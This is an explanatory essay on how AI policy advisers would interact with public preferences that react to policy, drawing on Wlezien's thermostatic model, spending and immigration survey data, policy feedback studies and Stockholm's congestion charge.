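# AI policy advisers and public preferences that react to policy

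## The loop between policy, public preferences and AI advice

An AI policy adviser is an AI system that recommends public policy or allocates public resources, whether or not officials must approve the result. To serve the public, it needs some measure of what people want, usually opinion surveys. But public preferences react to policy. People often ask for less of something once a government has provided more of it, and they sometimes come to accept a measure they had opposed. Advice that follows opinion therefore changes the opinion that the next advice will be based on. Political scientists have spent three decades studying how the public reacts to policy, mostly with data on government budgets. AI researchers have studied systems that alter the preferences they serve, but very little research connects the two subjects.

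Suppose a government spends 80 billion a year on health care, and the public would choose 100 billion if asked for a figure. A survey finds that people want more spending. The adviser recommends an increase of 10 billion, the legislature passes it, and spending rises to 90 billion. The next survey finds that people still want more, but less strongly, so the adviser recommends another, smaller increase. Each turn of the loop runs from measurement through advice, enactment and public reaction back to measurement. Researchers are already testing systems that could take the adviser's place. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents speak for individual people and divide a budget among competing priorities.

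### Ideal level, relative preference and gain

The standard account of how the public behaves in this loop comes from the political scientist Christopher Wlezien. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, pictured the public as a set of people spread along a line, from those who want little of a policy to those who want a great deal. The median person on that line fixes the public's ideal level, P*. The policy people actually live under is P. The relative preference, R, is the wish for more or less than now:

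R = P* − P

In the health case, R is 100 − 80 = 20. The public wants more when R is positive, wants less when it is negative, and is content when it is zero. The model requires only that some people want more than others. Wlezien thought that supposing citizens have budget figures in mind "would border on the absurd".

*Degrees of Democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2010) compares the public to a household thermostat and policymakers to the furnace. When the actual temperature differs from the preferred one, the thermostat sends a signal, the furnace responds, and the signal weakens as the room approaches the setting. In the same way, public demand for more of a policy falls after the policy increases and rises after it is cut. This thermostatic response appears in some policy areas and not in others. An AI policy adviser would be a controller between the thermostat and the furnace, and its design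 would determine how hard the furnace runs for a given signal.

A simple rule for such a controller is

next policy = current policy + g × R

where g, the gain, is the share of the measured gap that the adviser tries to close in one step. With a gain of 0.5, health spending goes from 80 to 90, then to 95, then to 97.5, while R shrinks from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5. With a gain of 1 spending reaches 100 at once. With a gain of 1.5 it jumps to 110, and the next survey finds a public that wants less.

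The rule is a simplified version of an equation that Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in a working paper also titled *Degrees of Democracy*, applied to budgets in the United States, Britain and Canada. In their equation, the change in spending depends on the previous year's relative preference, plus a constant, other influences such as the party in power, and chance. They used the previous year's preference because governments settle most of a budget during the fiscal year before it takes effect. For an elected government, researchers estimate the weight on R afterwards from the record. Soroka and Wlezien caution that a positive estimate does not prove that politicians followed the public, since both may have reacted to something else. In an AI adviser built on this rule, designers choose the weight, and it may not resemble the values estimated for legislatures.

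The arithmetic above makes the adviser's task easier than it would be in practice, because it gives R in billions and surveys do not. Since 1973, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on health, defense, welfare and so on. Researchers subtract the percentage who answer "too much" from the percentage who answer "too little". If 55% say too little and 15% say too much, net support for more spending is 40 points. Soroka and Wlezien defend this format by arguing that people probably think about most policies this way, and few could name the sum they want for schools or hospitals.

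The question still gives an adviser limited information. Wlezien pointed out that nobody observes P* directly and that the measures of R, P* and P have no common unit. Between a quarter and a half of the respondents in his data chose "about the right amount", which doesn't show how close they were to wanting more or less. As Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) note in *What moves (spending) mood?*, the question also doesn't mention cost, so respondents can ask for more of everything without giving up anything or paying higher taxes.

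An adviser therefore has to convert percentage points into money, and a mistake in the conversion has the same effect as changing the gain. Suppose its designers set g at 0.5 and the adviser estimates the gap of 20 billion as 40 billion. It will raise spending by 20 billion, as an accurate adviser with a gain of 1 would.

### A closing gap and a moving ideal

Demand for more health spending can fall after an increase because the gap between actual and ideal spending has narrowed, or because the public's ideal has fallen. Both can be described as preferences moving against the policy, but in the first case nobody has changed their mind about how much health care the country should buy. If spending rises from 80 to 90 and the ideal stays at 100, the gap, R, falls from 20 to 10.

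In the other event, people's ideal level of spending changes. It may drop from 100 to 90 because they dislike what the extra money bought, or because a recession makes them more cautious about spending in general. It may also rise to 110 if new clinics lead people to want better care, and the survey will then show demand as strong as before the increase.

| After spending rises from 80 to 90 | Ideal level (P*) | Relative preference (R) | Next recommendation at g = 0.5 |
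|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal stays put | 100 | 10 | 95 |
| The ideal falls | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| The ideal rises | 110 | 20 | 100 |

An adviser that had R in billions could add it to current spending to calculate the ideal in every row, and the simple rule would move policy toward that ideal each time. If R is in percentage points, the adviser cannot add it to spending, so it has to make an assumption about which event has occurred.

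Suppose the public's ideal level of spending stays at 100 billion, and each billion of the gap between that and actual spending produces two points of net support. The adviser doesn't know this. When spending rises from 80 billion to 90 billion, net support falls from 40 points to 20. An adviser that treats net support as a measure of how much people like the program will conclude that they now like it much less, and will recommend a return to 80 billion. Net support then recovers to 40 points, the adviser recommends another increase, and spending keeps moving between 80 billion and 90 billion while the public still wants 100 billion.

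The opposite mistake is just as serious. Suppose spending rises to 90 billion and the public's ideal rises from 100 billion to 105 billion. The gap is now 15 billion, and net support is 30 points. An adviser that assumes a fixed ideal will calculate that 10 billion of spending removed 10 points of demand, so removing the remaining 30 points will take another 30 billion. If it tries to close the whole gap at once, it will recommend spending 120 billion, which is 15 billion more than the public wants even after the rise in its ideal.

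Something close to this second error shows up in real data. Van Hauwaert and colleagues analyzed American opinion on education, environmental, health and welfare spending from 1976 to 2019. They could not observe the public's ideal level of spending, so they used the size of the economy as a stand-in, because there is evidence that people want more social spending when times are good. With the stand-in in the statistical model, demand for more spending fell as total social spending rose, as the thermostat comparison predicts. Without it, the estimated effect of spending turned positive. That estimate was too imprecise to mean much by itself, but the thermostatic response had disappeared. Spending and the ideal had both grown with the economy for decades, and each masked the effect of the other. An adviser trained on the same surveys and budgets, with no allowance for a moving ideal, could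 easily conclude that the public does not react against spending.

If the public's ideal changes with the economy, the adviser has a measurement problem that better data would ease. It is harder to deal with an ideal that changes in response to policy, because the adviser's own recommendations helped to change it.

### What to track, and whether the loop settles

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modeled a similar feedback loop between personal AI assistants and their users. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values, and at every step it corrects that model by a fixed share of the difference between the model and the user's current values. This is the adviser rule with different symbols. The user's values also drift toward the assistant's model, because the user relies on the assistant and adopts part of that model. Other forces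 in the simulation also act on users, including their neighbors and their own experience.

Their subject is personal assistants rather than governments, but the same drift is easy to apply to the health case. If the adviser closes a quarter of the gap each year, and the public's ideal moves a quarter of the way toward existing spending as people get used to it, then after one year spending is 85 and the ideal is 95. After two years they are 87.5 and 92.5, and they converge on 90. R is then zero, and the public is satisfied when surveyed. Whether the adviser has done its job depends on whether its designers meant it to serve the preference people had at the outset, 100, or the one they have grown used to, 90. If people would have been healthier at 100, this kind of survey will not detect the loss.

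So one question about any such adviser is what target it should track. AI researchers treat this question as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many definitions of alignment also mention an AI's goals and values, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that most research concentrates on behavior because scientists still know little about whether today's systems have coherent goals.

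The word "intend" is hard to apply to a policy adviser, because the people whose intentions count may want one thing before a policy and another after it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticize most approaches to alignment for treating human preferences as fixed targets to infer and satisfy, although preferences change and AI systems help to change them. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an AI that learns from people's moral judgments could follow their latest preferences, their earlier ones or some combination. The paper makes the choice depend on why the preferences changed, which a series of net support figures does not show. A policy adviser could also, for example, follow the opinion people will hold after living with a policy, or serve their welfare whatever their opinion.

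The other question is whether the loop can become unstable, so that policy and opinion keep swinging or swing more and more widely. This is separate from the choice of target. In the example where spending and the ideal meet at 90, the loop settles smoothly, but possibly at the wrong level. An adviser with an excellent target can still cause policy to swing back and forth around it.

Wlezien found that American opinion swung slowly, in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. He reasoned that preferences would have settled quickly if policymakers had responded to them alone, so he took the swings as a sign that policy followed opinion only in part. In the health case, preferences do settle quickly when the gain is moderate and the survey is fresh. But if the survey is a year out of date and the gain is 1, spending overshoots. The adviser first raises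 spending from 80 to 100, which is exactly right. A year later it is still using a survey taken when spending was 80, so it finds the same gap of 20 and raises spending to 120. The cuts that follow are also based on old surveys, and they take spending back past 100 to 80.

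## Why the public asks for less once policy delivers more

In the health care example, each increase in spending reduces demand for more, but only if people notice the increase. Most citizens pay little attention to public affairs, and governments change spending in dozens of areas every year. So when Wlezien tested the thermostat comparison in 1995, he could well have found that the public did not react to budgets at all.

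### Wlezien's test

Wlezien compared American opinion with federal budgets for defense and for five areas of social spending: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. His measure of relative preference was net support for more spending. Under his model, this stays where it is until something moves it, so he studied how it changed from one year to the next. Since R = P* − P, a change in R has to come from a change in the ideal or a change in policy:

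ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

Here Δ is the change since the previous year. The three quantities have no common unit, so Wlezien estimated a weight for each term. He predicted a positive weight for the ideal and a negative one for policy.

He also needed stand-ins for the ideal. For defense he took the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it, since a greater threat should make people want a larger military. For social spending he used a survey question about business conditions over the next five years, because earlier research had found that the public becomes more liberal when it is optimistic about the economy. His measure of policy was the percentage change, after inflation, in the money Congress appropriated. The equation he estimated for defense was

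change in net support = 11.53 + 0.66 × change in dislike of the Soviet Union + 0.60 × previous year's change in dislike − 2.70 × percentage change in appropriations

A 1% rise in defense appropriations lowered net support for more defense spending by 2.70 points, with a standard error of 0.41 and a likely range of about 1.8 to 3.6 points. Because the data covered only fifteen years, Ronald Reagan's military buildup could have produced the whole result, so Wlezien repeated the estimate without 1981 and 1982, when appropriations grew fastest. Support still dropped by 2.46 points. Politicians following opinion could not easily have produced the estimate either. If Congress raises budgets when people ask for more, budgets and demand will tend to rise together, which makes a negative reaction harder to find.

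Social spending gave a much weaker result.

| Net support for more spending on | Budget that changed | Effect of a 1% rise, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Defense | −2.70 | 0.41 |
| All five social areas | Total social spending | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| Welfare | Welfare | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Health | Health | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Education | Education | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Environment | Environment | −0.01 | 0.08 |
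| Big cities | Big cities | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Of the five social programs, welfare was the only one for which public preferences responded reliably to the program's own budget. People also responded to total social spending, but only a fifteenth as strongly as they did to defense spending. The estimate for total social spending uses 75 observations, from five areas over fifteen years. Because total spending has only one value per year, these contain less independent information than 75 separate observations would.

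Wlezien's explanation was that people hear a lot about the defense budget and very little about the budget for, say, urban development. They may learn only that Reagan cut social programs. One of his secondary findings supports this. Better-educated people reacted more strongly to social spending, while people at every level of education reacted about equally to defense spending.

The constant in the defense equation is 11.53, so if Congress had held defense appropriations level and feelings about the Soviet Union had not changed, net support for more spending would have risen by 11.5 points in a year. Appropriations had to grow by about 4% a year after inflation just to keep demand steady. For social spending, Wlezien put the figure at about 8%. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), he gave a lower figure, 2 to 3%, for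 American spending. The size of this drift is uncertain, but its direction has been consistent. An AI policy adviser that froze a budget should expect demand for more spending to grow, even if the program worked as well as before.

Wlezien found that the public reacted to the appropriations Congress passed, with no separate reaction to the president's budget requests or to the money agencies later spent. Most of the reaction to a defense budget had already appeared in polls taken in December, soon after Congress settled it. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett had earlier found no reaction to defense budgets. Wlezien attributed this partly to their averaging each year's polls, which mixed answers from before and after the decision. An adviser that dated a policy from the day the money was spent could make a similar mistake and conclude that opinion had moved before policy did.

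### A reaction to spending as a whole

Van Hauwaert and colleagues studied four areas of social spending, using one equation to estimate how support in each area responded to that area's own spending and to total spending across all four. An extra $100 billion of total social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support in each area by about 2.4 points that year, while the area's own spending had no reliable effect. If people followed each budget separately, they would have responded to the area's own spending instead of the total.

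The reaction to total spending was clear for health and the environment but weaker for welfare, where people may also react to welfare spending itself. It is impossible to tell from the data whether they do, because welfare spending and spending in the other three areas rose almost together. For education, neither spending, the economy nor the president's party had a reliable effect in the main analysis, but a reaction to spending appeared once the researchers accounted for the long upward trend in support for schools.

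If the public reacts to the total, applying the simple rule program by program would mislead an adviser. If welfare spending rose while health spending stayed the same, net support for health spending would fall too, and the adviser would recommend a smaller increase for health even though nothing about health care had changed. Defense and social spending are also linked. Wlezien found that when Americans wanted more defense spending because the Soviet threat had grown, their support for social spending fell, but that an improving economy raised support for social spending without lowering support for defense.

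Soroka and Wlezien studied whether people who never read a budget could learn from the news that spending has gone up, and described the results in the Niskanen Center interview. They collected stories from 17 newspapers and transcripts from six television stations, going back to 1980, and picked out the sentences that reported spending going up or down. For each fiscal year, they subtracted the number of "down" sentences from the number of "up" sentences. Individual sentences were often misleading or misclassified, but there were tens of thousands of them, and the totals followed real budgets fairly well for defense, welfare and health. In those areas, public opinion in turn followed the news. The connection did not hold for education or the environment.

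The researchers had expected people to react to each year's news, but people seemed to respond more to an impression built up over several years, so their reaction lagged. This lag is hard to reconcile with the quick reaction to defense budgets in December polls. A large defense bill may get enough coverage for people to notice it at once, while they notice a change in health spending only after years of smaller stories. If so, an adviser would have to assume a different delay for each policy area.

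### Reacting to who governs

Public preferences also shift when the presidency changes parties. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that, with spending and the economy held constant, net support for social spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. They estimated that having a Democratic president reduces demand as much as an additional $146 billion of social spending does. Wlezien looked for this effect in 1995 and did not find it, which suggests that it emerged later, as the parties moved apart.

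Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, argue that this kind of reaction is the main one. They doubt that citizens know how much Congress has appropriated for anything, but most citizens do know who the president is and that Democrats generally spend more than Republicans. From this, citizens can infer the direction of policy, usually correctly. Atkinson and colleagues call this the "implied thermostatic model". Their example is Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act, which required people to have health insurance. That idea came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the law resembled a plan that the Republican Mitt Romney had introduced in Massachusetts. The public nevertheless saw the law as decisively liberal, because a Democratic president had championed it and Democrats had passed it.

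The two accounts overlap. As Soroka pointed out in the Niskanen Center interview, Democratic presidents do on average make Democratic policies, so someone who reacts to the president's party is reacting to a reasonable forecast of policy. Van Hauwaert and colleagues add that the party effect may include the effects of laws and executive actions that their budget figures leave out. But the president's party cannot fully explain the reaction, since adding it to their equation reduced the estimated effect of $100 billion of spending only from 2.4 points to 2.1. Party loyalty is not a good explanation either, because it would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions after an election, and Wlezien described the two groups' reactions to spending as virtually identical.

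Because of the party effect, net support can change when policy has not. If a Democrat replaces a Republican as president and Congress leaves social spending unchanged, net support falls by about 3 points. An adviser that attributes every change in demand to spending will wrongly infer that the gap between actual and ideal spending has narrowed. Using an AI adviser would not remove the effect, because voters who judge a budget by the president's party would judge the adviser's budget the same way if the president adopted it.

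How a government delivers a benefit also affects the reaction. *How government spending moves public opinion* (Sides 2013) describes research by Christopher Ellis and Christopher Faricy on direct social benefits and tax breaks. The public became more conservative when the federal government spent more on programs such as Medicare and Social Security, but more liberal when it gave away more through tax breaks such as the mortgage interest deduction. Ellis and Faricy argue that people see direct benefits as liberal policy and tax breaks, which mostly help the better off, as conservative policy. An adviser that counted both as housing spending, for instance, would see opposite reactions to what looked like the same policy.

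### Immigration opinion from 2018 to 2026

American opinion on immigration has recently swung much faster than opinion on spending usually does. Gallup has asked since 1965 whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay the same. The share wanting a decrease rose from 41% in 2023 to 55% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) puts it at 29%. The drop in 2025 came after Donald Trump returned to office, declared a national emergency at the Mexican border and increased arrests and deportations inside the country. On the face of it, people who had wanted less immigration stopped asking for a decrease once they got one.

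Several other explanations fit the 2025 drop equally well. One is that people react to events at the border rather than to policy. The table compares Gallup's figures with the number of times the Border Patrol encountered migrants at the Mexican border in the twelve months to June of each year. The totals come from monthly counts in Gramlich (2026), *Migrant encounters at the U.S.-Mexico border are at their lowest level*, a Pew Research Center analysis.

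| Gallup's mid-year poll | President | Want immigration decreased | Border encounters, previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trump | 29% | 0.35 million |
| 2019 | Trump | 35% | 0.80 million |
| 2020 | Trump | 28% | 0.42 million |
| 2021 | Biden | 31% | 1.22 million |
| 2022 | Biden | 38% | 2.22 million |
| 2023 | Biden | 41% | 2.08 million |
| 2024 | Biden | 55% | 1.89 million |
| 2025 | Trump | 30% | 0.39 million |
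| 2026 | Trump | 29% | 0.04 million (July to December 2025 only) |

The early rows support the border explanation. Between 2018 and 2020, under the same president, encounters rose and then fell. Support for less immigration rose and fell with them, though by amounts not much larger than sampling error. The border was still quiet in 2026, with an average of 323 apprehensions a day in May (House Homeland Security Committee, *Border Brief*, 2026), and opinion hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 polls.

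The border explanation fits the 2024 figures poorly. Encounters fell by 9% from the previous year, yet the share wanting less immigration rose by 14 points. By the time of the poll, monthly encounters had already dropped by two-thirds from their peak the previous December. The explanation fits older figures no better. Encounters halved between 2006 and 2009, while the share wanting a decrease rose from 39% to 50%. A recession and the arrival of a Democratic president could both have contributed to that rise.

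News coverage may explain why concern kept rising in 2024. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* attributes the shift under Joe Biden partly to border crossings, which made immigration more prominent in the news and in voters' minds, and partly to the influence of political leaders. Good Authority's *Why Democrats should keep talking about immigration* describes how politicians and journalists went from criticizing Trump's policies, such as separating migrant families, to worrying about record crossings, and how public opinion shifted similarly. Opinion on immigration, like opinion on spending, may follow an impression that builds over several years. Encounters stayed near 2 million a year from 2022 to 2024, so that impression could have kept worsening even as the numbers came down.

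A worldwide turn against immigration is a less likely cause. According to Good Authority's *Why Americans have reversed their thinking on immigration*, most other countries that receive immigrants saw no similar shift in those years.

Another explanation is that Americans object to how Trump has carried out his policies. Brookings' *Americans are changing their minds about Trump's immigration policies* (2025) reports strong objections. These probably explain some of the opposition to mass deportation, but they don't explain well who changed their minds about the level of immigration. Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) shows that the share wanting less immigration fell most among Republicans, by 40 points to 48%, compared with 21 points among independents and 12 points among Democrats. Yet 85% of Republicans in the same poll approved of Trump's handling of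 immigration.

That pattern fits both a thermostatic response and a simpler explanation, that Republicans stopped complaining once their own party was in charge. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* (2026) gives fewer illegal crossings, the new president and changed political messages as likely joint reasons, and an annual poll cannot separate their effects. One successful prediction supports the thermostat comparison. Before the 2024 election, Good Morning America's *Why immigration is a better issue for Trump* warned that mass deportation and sharp limits on legal immigration would probably push opinion in a liberal direction again. But explanations based on the border or the president's party could have supported the same forecast.

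The June 2024 poll, in which 55% wanted less immigration, would have given an AI policy adviser good reason to recommend strong new restrictions. But Biden had already reached an agreement with Mexico on tighter enforcement in April and imposed new limits on asylum in June, and border encounters were falling quickly. They continued to fall, from about 84,000 in June to 47,000 in December, before Trump took office. New restrictions in proportion to that 55% would have added to measures that were already working.

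### Where the response is weak or absent

Wlezien also tried his model on crime, foreign aid and space exploration, but it did not work well for any of them. He thought people cared less about these areas and so learned little about what the government was doing in them. Atkinson and colleagues would instead explain the space result by the fact that Democratic and Republican governments have made much the same decisions about the program, so voters cannot infer NASA's budget from who is president.

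Political issues can be divided into three kinds. Partisan issues are those on which the parties regularly take opposite sides, such as taxes, regulation and the social safety net. Opinion on these issues moves against the party in power and swings back when the other party takes over. Opinion on nonpartisan issues, such as national parks, space and science funding, may drift or stay the same, but it does not follow changes of president. Opinion on issues of cultural change, such as racial equality, women's equality and gay rights, has moved in one direction for decades, because some people changed their minds and younger generations with different views replaced older ones.

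The thermostat comparison gives the wrong forecast for cultural change. Public support for gay rights grew for decades as policy expanded those rights. An adviser that relied on the comparison would have expected each expansion to satisfy some of the demand for equality and opinion to swing back. The policies may have caused some of the growth in support, which would make it self-reinforcing feedback.

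Whether public opinion on an issue reacts to policy can also change over time. According to Good Morning America, opinion on immigration showed no thermostatic pattern for a long time, but developed one as the two parties' policies diverged. An AI adviser trained on immigration surveys from the 1990s would have had no basis in that data for expecting the swings of the 2020s.

Most of the detailed evidence is American. Soroka and Wlezien compared the United States, Britain and Canada and found thermostatic responses in all three, but not in every spending area. They argued that federalism weakens the response, because when several levels of government pay for the same service, people cannot easily tell what the national government has done. Van Hauwaert and colleagues list studies from France, Japan, Mexico, Uruguay and elsewhere in which opinions on different policies rise and fall together,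 to varying degrees. One would expect this shared movement if people reacted to overall spending, but it could equally come from the economy, so it does not show that the public in those countries reacts to policy.

The rich and the poor mostly react to policy in similar ways, even though they gain and lose from different policies. Their preferred levels of spending differ, but their preferences usually move in the same direction, and Wlezien reported similar reactions across income groups. Income can also matter little compared with party. In Gallup's 2026 figures, 31% of people with household incomes below $50,000 and 27% of those above $100,000 wanted immigration decreased, compared with 48% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats.

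George W. Bush's tax cuts are an exception. They mainly helped the rich and, to a lesser extent, the middle class. Soroka noted in the Niskanen Center interview that the belief that taxes were too high fell most in these groups. An adviser watching only the national average would have seen this belief decline, but not that it declined mainly among the people who benefited from the cuts.

### Whether the question produces the answer

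A skeptic could say that the thermostatic response is an artifact of the survey question. If people have a fixed ideal level of spending, and are reporting whether the government spends more or less than that, then an increase is bound to reduce the number who answer "too little", so Wlezien's result would follow almost automatically from the question.

Higher spending can reduce demand for more only if people know, or correctly guess, that spending has changed. On the same question about too much or too little spending, demand fell by 2.70 points for defense but hardly responded to the budgets for cities or the environment. If the wording alone created the effect, it should have appeared in those areas too. The wording would also not explain why demand falls under a Democratic president when spending is the same.

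The skeptic is right, though, that net support can fall while people's ideal policy stays the same. Atkinson and colleagues say their own model could hold "even if no citizen ever changed views in an absolute sense". Finding out whether people's views have changed requires a survey question that does not refer to current policy.

Some of Gallup's immigration questions are about a change from the present, and others are not. Among the first kind, the share who wanted immigration decreased fell by 26 points between 2024 and 2026, and support for hiring "significantly more" border agents fell by 27, from 76% to 49%. Support for deporting everyone living in the country illegally, which is the same proposal whatever the current policy, fell by only 8 points, and the share who called immigration a good thing for the country rose by 9. The questions also differ in subject, so the comparison is rough.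 It suggests that much of the swing came from people comparing a fairly steady preference with a new situation, but that their underlying views moved too.

Answers to the two sorts of question can also move differently. Gallup found that the share of Republicans calling immigration a good thing rose from 39% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, then fell to 50% in 2026. The share who wanted immigration decreased stayed at 48% from 2025 to 2026, so an adviser that tracked only the question about levels would have missed the fall.

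## When policy changes what the public ultimately wants

In the thermostat comparison, the furnace has no effect on the temperature people want. Gallup's immigration polls suggest that policy can change what people want, since some answers moved even on questions that did not refer to current policy. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for any effect of an existing policy on later opinion, participation or politics. Feedback is self-reinforcing if it raises support for the policy that caused it, and self-undermining if it lowers that support. Feedback matters most to an AI policy adviser when it moves the public's ideal level of policy, because the adviser is then helping to set the level it is aiming for.

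### How a policy can move the ideal

Paul Pierson, whose 1993 article gave the field much of its vocabulary, separated resource effects from interpretive effects. A policy has resource effects when it gives people money or services that they then want to protect. It has interpretive effects when it changes how people understand an issue or their own place in society.

Resource effects can create a constituency. Andrea Campbell found that Social Security, the American public pension, drew older people into politics. In the 1980s and 1990s, when politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, older Americans were the only age group to respond with a surge of letters, which helped defeat the cuts. Theda Skocpol described a similar process from a century earlier. As Congress expanded pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War, more veterans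 joined the Grand Army of the Republic, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. Such a constituency can change what politicians hear even if the average citizen wants the same as before.

Interpretive effects often come from the way officials treat people. Joe Soss found that American welfare recipients whose case workers had wide discretion came to see government in general as arbitrary. In Sweden, Staffan Kumlin found that people who had used universal programs were more supportive of increased social spending than those who had used income-tested ones. A policy can also correct people's fears if the harm they expected never happens.

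Costs and losses can turn people against a policy, especially since most people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. When the Danish government announced cuts to student grants in the middle of a national survey, people interviewed after the announcement were less satisfied with the government than those interviewed before it. Even a new benefit can disappoint. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, cite research finding that the prescription drug benefit Congress added to Medicare in 2003 did not raise older people's support for the program, because the benefit was limited and became known for the "donut hole" in its coverage.

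### How large the effects are

Null results are common in the literature these examples come from. In *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, Larsen (2019) collected 65 published studies containing 578 estimates of how a policy affected people's attitudes or political participation. For 451 of the estimates, Larsen could calculate a test statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). Researchers usually call an effect significant only if this value is at least 1.96. The median was 1.62, so more than half of the 451 estimates fell short.

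Larsen could compare the size of the effect in 94 cases. On average, a difference of one standard deviation in policy went with a difference of 0.13 standard deviations in opinion or behavior. The largest effect was 0.73. The true average may be smaller, since journals tend to prefer papers that find an effect.

Effects on participation were about 0.1 larger than effects on general political attitudes. An adviser that relied on letters to officials or replies to public consultations might therefore see a stronger reaction to its policies than one that surveyed a random sample.

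Most of the studies compared people or countries at a single moment. This design makes it hard to tell whether a policy changed opinion or went to people who already liked it. It also provides little evidence about timing, although a policy may have both self-undermining and self-reinforcing effects, one soon after it begins and the other years later. Larsen excluded research on national averages, including Soroka and Wlezien's, so the review does not test the thermostatic response.

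### Reactions in 21 countries

In *Beyond Positive and Negative*, Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi argue that researchers have used "positive" and "negative" feedback to mean too many different things. They divide feedback by its direction, by whether people react to one program or to the welfare state as a whole, and by whether the reaction comes quickly or over many years. Their main refinement is in direction, where they distinguish "self-reinforcing" feedback, in which people want to keep a policy at its present size, from "accelerating" feedback, in which an expansion makes people want a further expansion.

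The difference is easiest to see when the public starts out content. Suppose health spending and the public's ideal level are both 80 billion, and the government raises spending to 90 billion.

| What happens to the ideal | New ideal (P*) | Relative preference (R) | Type of reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises past the new spending | 95 | 5 | Accelerating |
| It rises to the new spending | 90 | 0 | Self-reinforcing, in the narrow sense |
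| It stays put | 80 | −10 | Thermostatic only |
| It falls | 75 | −15 | Self-undermining |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart with a survey that only asks whether people want more or less spending. Busemeyer and colleagues used this kind of survey, with answers from 21 wealthy democracies in 1996 and 2006. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "much more" spending to "much less", with a warning that "much more" might require higher taxes. The researchers sorted the respondents in each country into 27 groups by age, education and social class, and compared the groups' average answers with what their governments had spent in the previous five years.

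| Demand for more spending on | Where spending on that area was higher | Where total social spending was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Pensions | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Health | Lower in most versions of the analysis | Lower only with few controls |
| Education | Mostly no reliable difference | Higher after three to five years |

Busemeyer and colleagues describe the unemployment result as self-undermining feedback, but they acknowledge that people may not have changed their view of what government should do. The same pattern would appear if people in every country had the same fixed ideal and some governments had come closer to it.

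The education result is better evidence of a moving ideal, because a fixed ideal would not by itself lead people in generous welfare states to ask for more. But there are other possible explanations. For example, countries with expensive pensions may have less left for schools, which would increase demand for education spending without changing anyone's ideal. The result also stopped being significant when the researchers dropped groups of fewer than twenty people. They suspect that accelerating feedback is more likely in newer policy areas, such as early childhood education, where governments still have room to expand, but they did not test this.

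### Americans and the Affordable Care Act

Following the same people over time shows more clearly whether a policy changes minds. Jacobs and Mettler surveyed 1,200 Americans in the fall of 2010, a few months after Barack Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, and interviewed 792 of them again in 2014. By then the law's subsidized insurance markets were a year old, and many states had expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

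People noticed what the law had done for them. The odds of reporting a greater effect on their family's access to care were 2.7 times as high for people who had gained insurance since 2010 as for those insured in both years. The odds also rose by a factor of 1.6 for each step up the scale on which people rated the subsidies' effect on their family. Both results control for what the same people had said in 2010, and party loyalty made no significant difference to either.

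Yet people who benefited did not become more favorable to the law as a whole. Neither gaining insurance nor getting help with drug costs reliably affected overall support, and using the subsidies, if anything, slightly reduced it. People who used the subsidies were also more likely to think the law had raised their taxes. Losing insurance or remaining uninsured slightly reduced support. Support depended more on party and trust in government than on these experiences.

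The best predictor of support was a belief that the law was good for the country. Jacobs and Mettler take this as a sign that people were thinking about more than their own interests. But people who like a law will usually also say that it helps the country, and respondents answered both questions in the same interview, so the evidence is weaker than it seems. The sample was also small for studying people who gained insurance, so the study could have missed a modest effect on their support.

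In this case, an adviser that looked only at overall approval would have concluded that the benefits had not affected public opinion. One that asked only about access to care would have expected support for the law to grow. The second adviser's forecast would have been more accurate in the long run. Busemeyer and colleagues recount that supporters of the law came to outnumber opponents after Donald Trump took office in 2017 and Republicans tried to repeal it.

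Michael Sances and Joshua Clinton found that approval was higher in states that had expanded Medicaid than in those that had not, but only after the 2016 election. The thermostat comparison would also predict a shift toward government health care under a Republican president, but both groups of states had the same president, so a national reaction against Trump cannot easily explain the difference between them. A more likely reason is that people with Medicaid coverage, or with relatives who had it, now thought they could lose it.

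### Congestion charges in Stockholm

Drivers start paying a congestion charge on the first day, but its benefits are uncertain until it has been running for some time. Stockholm introduced one in January 2006, although most residents opposed it. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised voters that there would be no tolls, but the Green Party demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government.

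*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compiles six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the congestion charge. The figures leave out people who didn't know how they would vote.

| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after the charge became permanent | 65% |
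| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22% during charging hours. In September 2006, 53% of voters in the city's referendum chose to keep the charge. The 2007 and 2010 surveys covered only the city, where support was about 3 points higher than in the surrounding county, but this difference explains little of the rise.

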